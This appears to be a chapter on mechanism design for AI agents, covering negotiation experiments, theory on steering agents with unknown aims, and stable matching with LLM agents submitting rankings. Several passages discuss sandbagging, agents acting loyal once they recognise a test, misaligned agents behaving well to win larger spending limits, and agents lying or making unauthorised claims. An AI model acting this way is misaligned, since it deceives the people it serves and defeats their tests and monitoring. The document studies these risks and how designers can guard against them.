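Better models can also increase the total gains from a negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining and found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and more often avoided contracts that would lose them money. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. When delay had a cost, the agents kept only 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational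 bargainers. A buyer who cares about time should therefore measure an agent's speed as well as the price it negotiates.

Without an AI agent, many principals would have to bargain for themselves. *PieArena* (2026) tested AI agents on cases from business-school negotiation courses and found that several matched or beat top students. A person with a mediocre agent may well do better than she would alone but still lose to someone with an excellent one.

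Checking an agent also means deciding how hard it should push. When no worthwhile deal existed in the Yale simulations, sellers facing o3 accepted a loss 5% of the time, while o3 as a buyer almost never did. This would benefit o3's principal, but many people wouldn't want an agent to win that way for them. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

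#### Rules that make bargaining skill matter less

A market's designer can reduce the advantage of having a better agent. In a second-price auction, Ada's agent needs to know what the painting is worth to her and bid that amount, which a weak model can do as well as a strong one. Clever bidding also gains nothing under fixed prices or McAfee's rule for larger markets. Project Deal was close to the opposite extreme, because its agents haggled in ordinary language with no set procedure.

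This is an argument for strategyproof rules even where misreporting does little harm to the group as a whole. With one buyer and one seller, the theoretical limit on bargaining means that such a rule must give up some sales. The rule also doesn't correct an agent's misunderstanding of its principal, since an agent that thinks the painting is worth €50 to Ada will honestly report €50.

### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

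The agent in Project Deal that looked most disloyal bought itself 19 ping-pong balls because its principal had told it to buy itself a gift. The models that Bergemann and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning are a better example of agents pursuing something other than their principal's goals, since some became more willing to accept losses despite instructions to avoid them.

Agents can also say things their principals never authorised. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent in Project Deal claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person online. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to serious problems when many agents interact, so testing an agent alone may not be enough.

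In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to direct an agent whose goals and abilities are unknown. Their theory requires only that the agent's choices be consistent enough to look as if it were pursuing some goal, whether or not the software has desires.

In their model, an agent's type consists of the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the world and the information it can gather. The agent first reports its type, and the designer's mechanism replies with a recommended action. The agent then learns something new, such as the condition of a bike, and chooses what to do. Its total payoff is

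u(a, θ) + R(t̂, a, θ)

where a is the action, θ the facts of the case, and t̂ the type it reported. The function u describes the agent's own preferences, and R is the reward that the designer sets. A reward could be a score in training. It could also be a permission, since forbidding an action amounts to giving it a reward of minus infinity.

#### Why an ability can be hidden but not faked

An AI agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. This assumes that the test measures the ability and that the agent can't get the answers from somewhere else. An agent can fake preferences, however, because a disloyal agent can claim to be loyal as easily as a loyal one can.

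The asymmetry is useful only if more able agents are also more loyal. Suppose the right price for a bike is €500 or €550, depending on its condition, which only the agent can judge. A strongly biased agent spends €40 too much and a weakly biased one €10 too much. A spending limit of €525 cuts the strongly biased agent's error to €25 in both cases. But it increases the weakly biased agent's error on a bike in good condition, from €10 too much to €25 too little.

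Ada would like to remove the limit only for the weakly biased agent, but either agent could claim to be that one. If more capable agents are less biased, she can set a difficult test and remove the limit for any agent that passes. The weakly biased agent would then want to pass, and the other wouldn't be capable of passing. If more capable agents are more biased, she would want to restrict the ones that pass, so the capable agents would fail on purpose.

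Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove a more general version of this. When more capable agents are less biased, a designer can do as well as if she knew each agent's abilities and bias. When more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, and she can do no better than to give all agents the same set of permitted actions. A buyer who gives extra freedom to agents with high test scores is therefore assuming that more capable agents are less biased.

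#### Honesty and obedience

A version of the revelation principle also holds here. A direct mechanism can achieve the same result as any procedure the designer has in mind. In a direct mechanism, the agent reports its type honestly, receives a recommendation it can carry out, and follows it.

As in the proof for ordinary mechanisms, the new mechanism runs the original procedure on the agent's behalf, then recommends the action that an agent of the reported type would have taken. Lying gives the agent no new options. An agent that can pass for another type can, by definition, pass every test that the other type can, so it could already have sent the same message in the original procedure. It could also have taken any action it can take now. Since it gained nothing from these options before, it gains nothing from them in the new mechanism.

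Honesty and obedience have to hold together. For an agent of type t, the requirement is

E[u(a, θ) + R(t, a, θ)] ≥ E[u(a′, θ) + R(t̂, a′, θ)]

where a is the recommended action. It must hold for every type t̂ that the agent can pass for, and for every way of choosing an action a′ that the agent can carry out. E is the average given the agent's beliefs.

Checking the two separately can miss a problem. Suppose a shopping service rewards its agents with points. Agents that can search the whole market should do so, and agents that can't should buy the best item on a short list. One agent can search the whole market, but its training has left it with a preference for a shop on the list, and buying there is worth 3 points to it.

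| What the agent does | Value of its preference | Points from the service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its ability and searches the market | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reports its ability but buys from the favoured shop | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hides its ability and buys the best item on the list | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hides its ability and buys from the favoured shop | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The agent gains nothing by only disobeying or only lying, but it gains a point by doing both. The service gives 2 points when the agent does both because it doesn't check whether an agent with limited abilities chose the best item on the list. The service could fix this by checking, or by raising the reward for an honest search to at least 5 points.

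*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this theory to long-term relationships. Tian distinguishes an agent's abilities from its permissions, and also distinguishes tests, which limit what an agent can claim, from monitoring, which shows how it behaves. A principal can start with a low spending limit and raise it after good conduct, which gives the agent a reason to behave well now. But a patient agent whose aims differ from its principal's might behave well on ten €50 purchases to get the chance to misuse a €5,000 limit, so the principal has to keep monitoring as the limit rises.

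Both papers are theoretical, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris deliberately use simple examples. To apply their results, a designer would need at least a rough idea of which biases are likely and how they relate to ability, but there is little evidence about either for commercial agents.

### Tests that a buyer can run

#### Compare rankings

To test whether an agent understands her preferences, a buyer can rank some items privately, have the agent rank the same items after its usual interview, and count the pairs on which they agree. Ten items are too few for one person, since a score like the average in Project Swap could easily be luck. About 19% of random rankings would agree with hers on at least 28 of the 45 pairs. With 30 items, only about 4% of random rankings would agree with hers on at least 61% of the pairs.

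She should also get a ranking from an agent that hasn't interviewed her. If that agent scores as well as the first, the interview added nothing. If she ranks the items again a week later and matches her first ranking on only 85% of pairs, she can't expect an agent to do much better.

#### Swap models

A buyer can test for weak bargaining by changing only the model and keeping the items, instructions and price limits the same. A household would struggle to learn much from this because it makes too few purchases. Judging by the p-value for the 44 items in Project Deal, a comparison based on only ten would have a margin of error of about $6.50 per item, well above the $3.64 difference that Anthropic found. A company that makes hundreds of purchases could run the test itself, and a consumer organisation could run it for everyone else.

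Some of the trials should offer no worthwhile deal, to test whether the agent walks away. As a seller negotiating against o3, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5% of such cases. A tester would need 25 of these trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that common at least once, and 129 for a fault at GPT-4.1's average rate of 2.3%.

#### Replay the market

A single negotiation can go well or badly by chance, so the buyer should run the same market many times and change one thing at a time. Suppose a company replays 200 purchases of office chairs with these results:

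| Version of the agent | Average gain per purchase |
|---|---|
| As sold | €40 |
| With the staff's own rankings of the chairs | €70 |
| With their rankings and a stronger model | €90 |
| With both, and no commission from suppliers | €100 |

By this count, misunderstanding costs the company €30 per purchase, weak bargaining €20 and the commission €10. The order of the changes can affect these figures, since a stronger model may not help while the agent is still looking for the wrong chairs, so the company should also try each change alone. The company will also need stand-ins for the suppliers' agents, and real suppliers may behave differently, especially once they learn how the company's agent bargains.

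The results for the commission are the least reliable, because a disloyal agent can behave loyally if it recognises the test, whereas an agent cannot bargain better in a test than it is able to. The company should therefore also check a random sample of real purchases, for example by having an independent agent get a second quote for one in twenty.

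## Matching people to places when AI agents submit the rankings

Some markets use rankings instead of prices to match families to public school places or young doctors to hospital training posts. Applicants rank the places, schools or employers rank the applicants, and a central rule turns the rankings into assignments. Many people already ask AI systems for help with their rankings, and an agent could just as easily submit the rankings for them.

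A matching is stable if no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than the partners they got, and nobody has a partner they would rather do without. An unstable matching gives people a reason to go around it. For example, an employer can phone the applicant it wanted, and the applicant will accept. The economist Alvin Roth found that centralised matching systems rarely succeed unless they produce stable matchings.

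### Deferred acceptance

In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that always finds a stable matching. When students apply to schools, it works like this:

1. Each student applies to the first school on their list.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Schools compare new applicants with the ones they hold, keep the best and reject the others.
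4. When no school rejects anyone, the provisional places become final.

The students only submit their lists, and a computer runs the rounds. Suppose three schools have one seat each:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | South | North | East |
| Ben | North | South | East |
| Cleo | North | South | East |
| North | Ada | Cleo | Ben |
| South | Ben | Ada | Cleo |
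| East | Ben | Ada | Cleo |

Ada applies to South, and Ben and Cleo apply to North. North holds Cleo and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to South, which prefers him to Ada and rejects her. Ada applies to North, which prefers her to Cleo and rejects Cleo. Cleo applies to South, which also rejects her, so she goes to East. Ada ends up at North and Ben at South.

The result has to be stable. If Ada prefers South to the school she got, she must have applied to South already, and it rejected her for someone it ranks higher. Schools only replace a student with one they prefer, so South still prefers every student it has to Ada.

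Each student also gets the best school they could have in *any* stable matching. If this were false, there would be a first time that a school rejected a student it could have had in some stable matching. Say North rejects Ben for Cleo. No school that Cleo could get in a stable matching has rejected her yet, so she likes North at least as much as any of them. In the stable matching that puts Ben at North, Cleo must then be somewhere she likes less. But North prefers Cleo to Ben, so she and North would both rather have each other, which means that matching isn't stable.

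Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the students. The proof uses the fact that, for a given set of lists, every stable matching leaves the same people without a place. Suppose a false list gets Ada into North. That matching would also be stable if she had listed only North. Now suppose she lists her true preferences in order and stops at North. If this left her without a place, the result would also be stable for the list with only North on it. That list would then have one stable matching that gives Ada a place and another that doesn't, which is impossible. So her true list up to North gets her North or a school she prefers. Adding schools she likes less can't hurt her, because she never has to apply to them.

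Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, credit Lester Dubins and David Freedman with proving this in 1981 and add that no other stable rule is strategyproof for applicants.

The protection comes from making acceptances provisional. Boston's public schools used to make them final in each round. Under that rule, honest lists would put Cleo at North and Ada at South in the first round. South would then be full, so Ben would end up at East even though South ranks him first. He could have got into South by falsely listing it as his first choice. Boston replaced the rule in 2005, largely to remove this incentive to submit false rankings.

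### Roth's impossibility theorem

Under deferred acceptance, only the side that applies can never gain by misreporting its rankings, and Roth proved in 1982 that no stable rule can guarantee this for both sides. An example with two applicants and two employers is enough to show why.

Suppose Ada would most like to work at a bakery and Ben at a café, but each would rather have the other job than none. The bakery prefers Ben and the café prefers Ada, but each would rather hire its second choice than nobody. Two matchings are stable. One gives both applicants their favourite job, and the other gives both employers their favourite applicant.

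If the rule picks the stable matching the applicants prefer, the bakery can gain by listing only Ben. The rule then can't send Ada to the bakery. It can't send Ben to the café either, because Ada would have no job, and she and the café would both rather be matched with each other. The only stable matching left sends Ben to the bakery and Ada to the café, so the bakery gets the applicant it wanted.

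If the rule picks the employers' favourite, Ada can gain in the same way by listing only the bakery. Tossing a coin between the two matchings wouldn't help, since either lie would raise the chance of the liar's preferred matching from 50% to 100%.

This is less bleak than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, because a designer can still ensure that nobody on one side of the match gains by misreporting their rankings. *Strategy-Proof Approximation Algorithms for the Stable Marriage Problem* (2019) explains that the designer can choose which side by deciding who makes the proposals. The other side gets its worst result among all stable matchings.

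### Top trading cycles

In the school example, Ada is at North but prefers South, and Ben is at South but prefers North. If they swapped, both would get their first choice and Cleo would still be at East. But Cleo prefers North to East, and North ranks her above Ben, so the new matching wouldn't be stable. No other stable matching is better for any student than the one from deferred acceptance, so no matching in this market is both stable and efficient for the students.

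*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of students in New York City's high school match could have been assigned to a school they ranked above the one they got.

A mechanism called top trading cycles finds such swaps. Each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student it ranks highest. Following these choices eventually leads back to a student or school already on the path, so there is always at least one circle. Here, Ada points to South, South to Ben, Ben to North, and North back to Ada. Each student in a circle gets the school they point to and leaves, and the others repeat the process. Ada gets South, Ben gets North, and Cleo gets East.

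The result is efficient for the students because each leaves with their favourite of the places that remain. It is also strategyproof for them. Any chain of arrows that leads to Ada stays in place until she leaves, so she loses nothing by pointing to her favourite first, and she can't stop a circle that doesn't include her.

### When to use each mechanism

The right choice between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles depends on what the rankings of students or applicants represent. Deferred acceptance suits employers who could hire outside the system and schools where priority is a right, for example because a child lives nearby. If North were such a school, Cleo could fairly complain under top trading cycles that it admitted Ben ahead of her.

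Top trading cycles suits places that have no preferences, because there is no risk that a place and an applicant will arrange a match they both prefer. If tenants in public housing want to exchange flats, each flat can point first to its current tenant, so that nobody ends up with a flat they like less. When applicants have no claims to particular places, a designer can use *random serial dictatorship*, which draws their names in random order and lets each pick from what is left. This method is strategyproof and leaves no swaps that would benefit everyone involved.

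*Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* is a compromise. Cleo's application to North gained her nothing but caused the rejections that kept Ben and Ada from their first choices, so the mechanism removes North from her list and runs again. This puts Ada at South and Ben at North. The mechanism isn't strategyproof, but people rarely know enough to exploit this. In one human experiment that Hoshino and colleagues describe, 65–70% of participants reported their preferences honestly under this mechanism, compared with 45–55% under ordinary deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof.

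### Obvious strategyproofness

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for why people lie when lying can't help them. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if, whenever a participant could start lying, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of lying.

The second-price auction fails this test. If Ada bids her true value of €90 for the painting, she might lose and gain nothing, whereas if she bids €95, she might be the only bidder and get the painting free. To see that €90 is still the better bid, she has to compare the outcomes of the two bids for each possible rival bid.

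An auction with a rising price passes the test, although it produces the same winner and price. While the price is below €90, Ada gains nothing if she leaves, and she can't end up worse off by planning to stay until it reaches €90. Once the price is above €90, she can't gain by staying.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that stable matching generally can't pass it, however the designer arranges the questions. Their proof uses three schools that rank the students in a circle. School X ranks them Ada, Ben, Cleo. School Y ranks them Ben, Cleo, Ada, and school Z ranks them Cleo, Ada, Ben. Suppose everyone knows that each student has one of two rankings:

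| | One possible ranking | The other possible ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X |
| Ben | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y |
| Cleo | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |

Any procedure must at some point ask a student which ranking is theirs. The example is symmetrical, so we can assume it asks Ada first, and that her true ranking is Y, X, Z. If she answers honestly, she can end up with only X, her second choice, if Ben's favourite is Z and Cleo's is Y. If she lies, she can get Y if Ben and Cleo both like X best. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so the procedure isn't obviously strategyproof. Lying can't help her in any particular case, but she has to work through the cases to see this.

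A large market almost certainly contains three schools and three students with this pattern if the schools' rankings are random. The problem disappears if all the schools rank students identically, for instance by the same exam score. The designer can then let students choose in order of score, starting with the highest, and each student only has to pick from the schools that are left. This only works if students choose in turn, because collecting complete rankings in advance makes them think about hypothetical cases again.

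Ashlagi and Gonczarowski conclude that better explanations may not prevent mistakes under deferred acceptance, and that participants may have to trust the advice to rank honestly. An AI agent might have less trouble, since it can check many cases or may already know the theorem behind that advice.

### Whether AI agents report honestly

Hoshino and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. They used five sets of preferences and described each market in three ways, as job hunting, high school admissions or nursery places. They ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible.

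| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants? | Honest reports by people | Honest reports by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini |

In the first two rows, the agents had the same preferences and instructions as the people. The human figures in the other rows come from less comparable experiments.

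The agents lied most under the old Boston rule, and those that lied usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have gotten by ranking honestly. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, lying often got them a worse place. So a mechanism that is safe with people because its loopholes are hard to find may be less safe with agents that search for them, even if they search poorly.

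Gemini's lies under top trading cycles are harder to explain, because lying couldn't have helped it. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the more complicated rules. Agents were also somewhat less honest when the researchers described the market as job hunting, although only the names had changed. Honesty fell most clearly for GPT-5.2 under deferred acceptance, its efficiency-adjusted version and top trading cycles.

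Using a mechanism generally worked better than letting agents negotiate freely. Deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents talked to randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, they reached a stable matching in at most 60% of trials in any setting. Agents who could choose whom to contact did better and sometimes found a stable matching nearly every time, but only with certain preferences.

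The high honesty rates may partly reflect the models' training data. Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy, although their instructions mentioned neither. Deferred acceptance is famous, so a model can remember that honesty is best without working it out, but it couldn't do this with a new mechanism. GPT-5.2 also ran with reasoning turned off, and a model that reasons for longer might find more of the lies that lead to a better match.

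Both models received their principals' true rankings, but real agents would have to learn them. Anthropic's Project Swap showed that an agent learns only part of its principal's rankings from a short chat.

### How the wording of the rules changes the reports

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, studied four older or smaller models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The models acted as students in markets with four students and four schools, under deferred acceptance. The researchers ran each version of the instructions about 50 times and counted how many pairs of schools each submitted list put in the wrong order.

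| What the agents read besides the rules | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4.2% |
| A statement that a rejection only moves an application to the next choice | 0.2% |
| A description of the possible outcomes as a tree | 1.7% |
| Advice to think ahead to one rejection | 7.8% |
| Advice to think ahead to two rejections | 5.1% |
| A question about what the other students will do | 5.1% |
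| A question about what the others expect the agent to do | 9.1% |

An average of 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order could still mean that one list in four had two neighbouring schools swapped. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so one such swap gets 17% of them wrong. With the statement about rejections, about one list in 80 would have a swap like this.

Telling the agents *why* honesty is safe helped most, while asking them to think strategically usually made them do worse. The last question in the table raised Gemma's error rate from 2.6% to 14.3%. A company that tells its admissions assistant to consider the competition carefully could get worse lists than one that gives no advice. But the effect varied by model, and Gemini improved slightly when asked about other students.

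Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategyproof version of the same market, which was possible because the schools' rankings were similar enough. They asked students one at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. The recorded lists contained no pairs in the wrong order, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a student who gets a place after one answer has given no pair to check. When the researchers checked individual answers, Claude got 16 of 194 wrong, Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong, and the other two models got none wrong. These rates can't be compared with the errors in complete lists, so it is still unclear whether the simpler questions help in matching.

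They did help in auctions. In a sealed second-price auction for items worth up to $49, Gemma bid an average of $5.30 below its true value. In an auction with a rising price, it dropped out only $0.30 below its true value.

More capable models made almost no mistakes in the auctions, but an unfamiliar description could still mislead them. When the instructions described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bids to an average error of $8.70. It often used the formula that would be correct if winners paid their own bids. GPT-5 was unaffected. A designer should explain to agents why honesty is safe, and also test the exact wording on every model that applicants are likely to use.

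### When many applicants use the same assistant

The largest example so far is university admission in China, where 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 entrance exam, the gaokao. Students can give an AI assistant their scores, provincial rank, subjects and preferences, and it returns a list of universities and degrees. More than 10 million people used Baidu's assistant on a single day in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). *How AI is changing the way China’s students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes families using AI for advice they used to get from teachers, relatives and consultants.

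*AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) reports a survey in which 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft an application plan. The research company behind the survey expected over 92 million users in 2026. That is about seven users per candidate, so the figure must include many relatives and younger students, or count some people more than once.

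CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports a warning from Chinese education experts that relying too heavily on these tools could produce a surge of similar applications. Suppose a degree course had 100 places and 80 applicants last year, so everybody got in. An assistant trained on last year's data tells 300 more students they are almost certain to get in. If 60 of them apply, the course has 140 applicants and the real chance is about 71%.

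Deferred acceptance doesn't prevent this, because the assistant has still given students false information about their chances. With a long list, each student does best to rank the courses honestly, and one who misses out on a course moves on to her next choice. But many systems limit the length of the list, so students have to guess where they have a chance, and honesty is no longer always best. A student who used her last line on a place she wrongly thought was certain may end up with nothing.

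*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in New York City, where students choose from over 900 high school programmes. The city already tells applicants when their chance of getting into a programme is at least 99%. The researchers simulated also recommending each good nearby programme to every student who had at least that chance of getting in. Acceptance rates fell sharply as more students followed the advice, and students with the fewest good schools nearby suffered most.

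Their solution limits how many students receive a recommendation for each programme. They used past applications to set the limits, then divided the recommendations among students. In a randomised trial during the 2025–26 admissions, 16.4% of the 444 students who received recommendations ranked at least one recommended programme. In a control group of 822, 10.5% ranked a programme that the system would have recommended to them. No student in the first group was rejected by a recommended programme. In that group, 5.6% got a place at a recommended programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

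The trial shows that students follow such advice, but 444 students are too few to crowd a city's schools, so the evidence about congestion comes from the simulations.

Limits of this kind create a conflict of loyalty for a commercial assistant. If a programme has room for 20 more students and would suit 60 of the assistant's users, the assistant has to withhold a good option from 40 of the people it is supposed to serve. A city can set a public rule for who gets the recommendation. A company might be tempted to give the best recommendations to users who pay more, and competing companies can't see how many students their rivals have sent to the same place.

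Mistakes that many agents share are a danger here, as they are when AI delegates vote. The results for Gemma suggest that one sentence in an assistant's instructions could distort thousands of lists at once. Before each admissions season, the operator of a matching system could test for this by asking popular assistants to write lists for invented students with known preferences and checking the results.

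### AI agents on the unprotected side

Roth's theorem implies that employers may gain by lying when applicants make the proposals. The bakery gained by listing only Ben, but it had to know that the café preferred Ada. If the café had also preferred Ben, he would have gone there. The bakery would then have hired nobody, and Ada, whom it would have hired if it had been honest, would have had no job.

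Few employers know enough about one another to take this risk, but an AI agent could reduce it with little computation. An employer with one post and 50 applicants could rank them all in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. Its agent needs to consider only 50 lists, though, because no false list can do better than the honest list cut off at the right point. As in an election, the agent could predict the lists others will submit, simulate the result of each cut-off and pick the best.

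In a large market, the search would often find no profitable misreport. An employer can gain only if it would get different applicants in different stable matchings, which is usually rare in markets of that size. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski cite several papers showing that deferred acceptance is approximately strategyproof for both sides.

A company that sells ranking software to many employers could do more, because it would see their lists and not have to guess them. It could cut each employer's list just below the applicant that employer would get if employers made the proposals. The only stable matching left would then be the one employers like best. Applicants would get their worst result from any stable matching, even though they had all reported honestly under a rule that is strategyproof for them.

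Hoshino and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence about how likely this is, because only the applicants' agents chose what to report when a mechanism was in use. Public school systems can avoid the danger by setting priorities through published rules that schools can't change, such as priority by distance from home.

Employers need to use their own judgment, so a job-matching system needs other safeguards. It could forbid software companies from combining their clients' lists. It could also require employers to wait until the next season before hiring anyone they had left off their list. The bakery could still list only Ben, but if it failed to get him, it couldn't hire Ada the next day.
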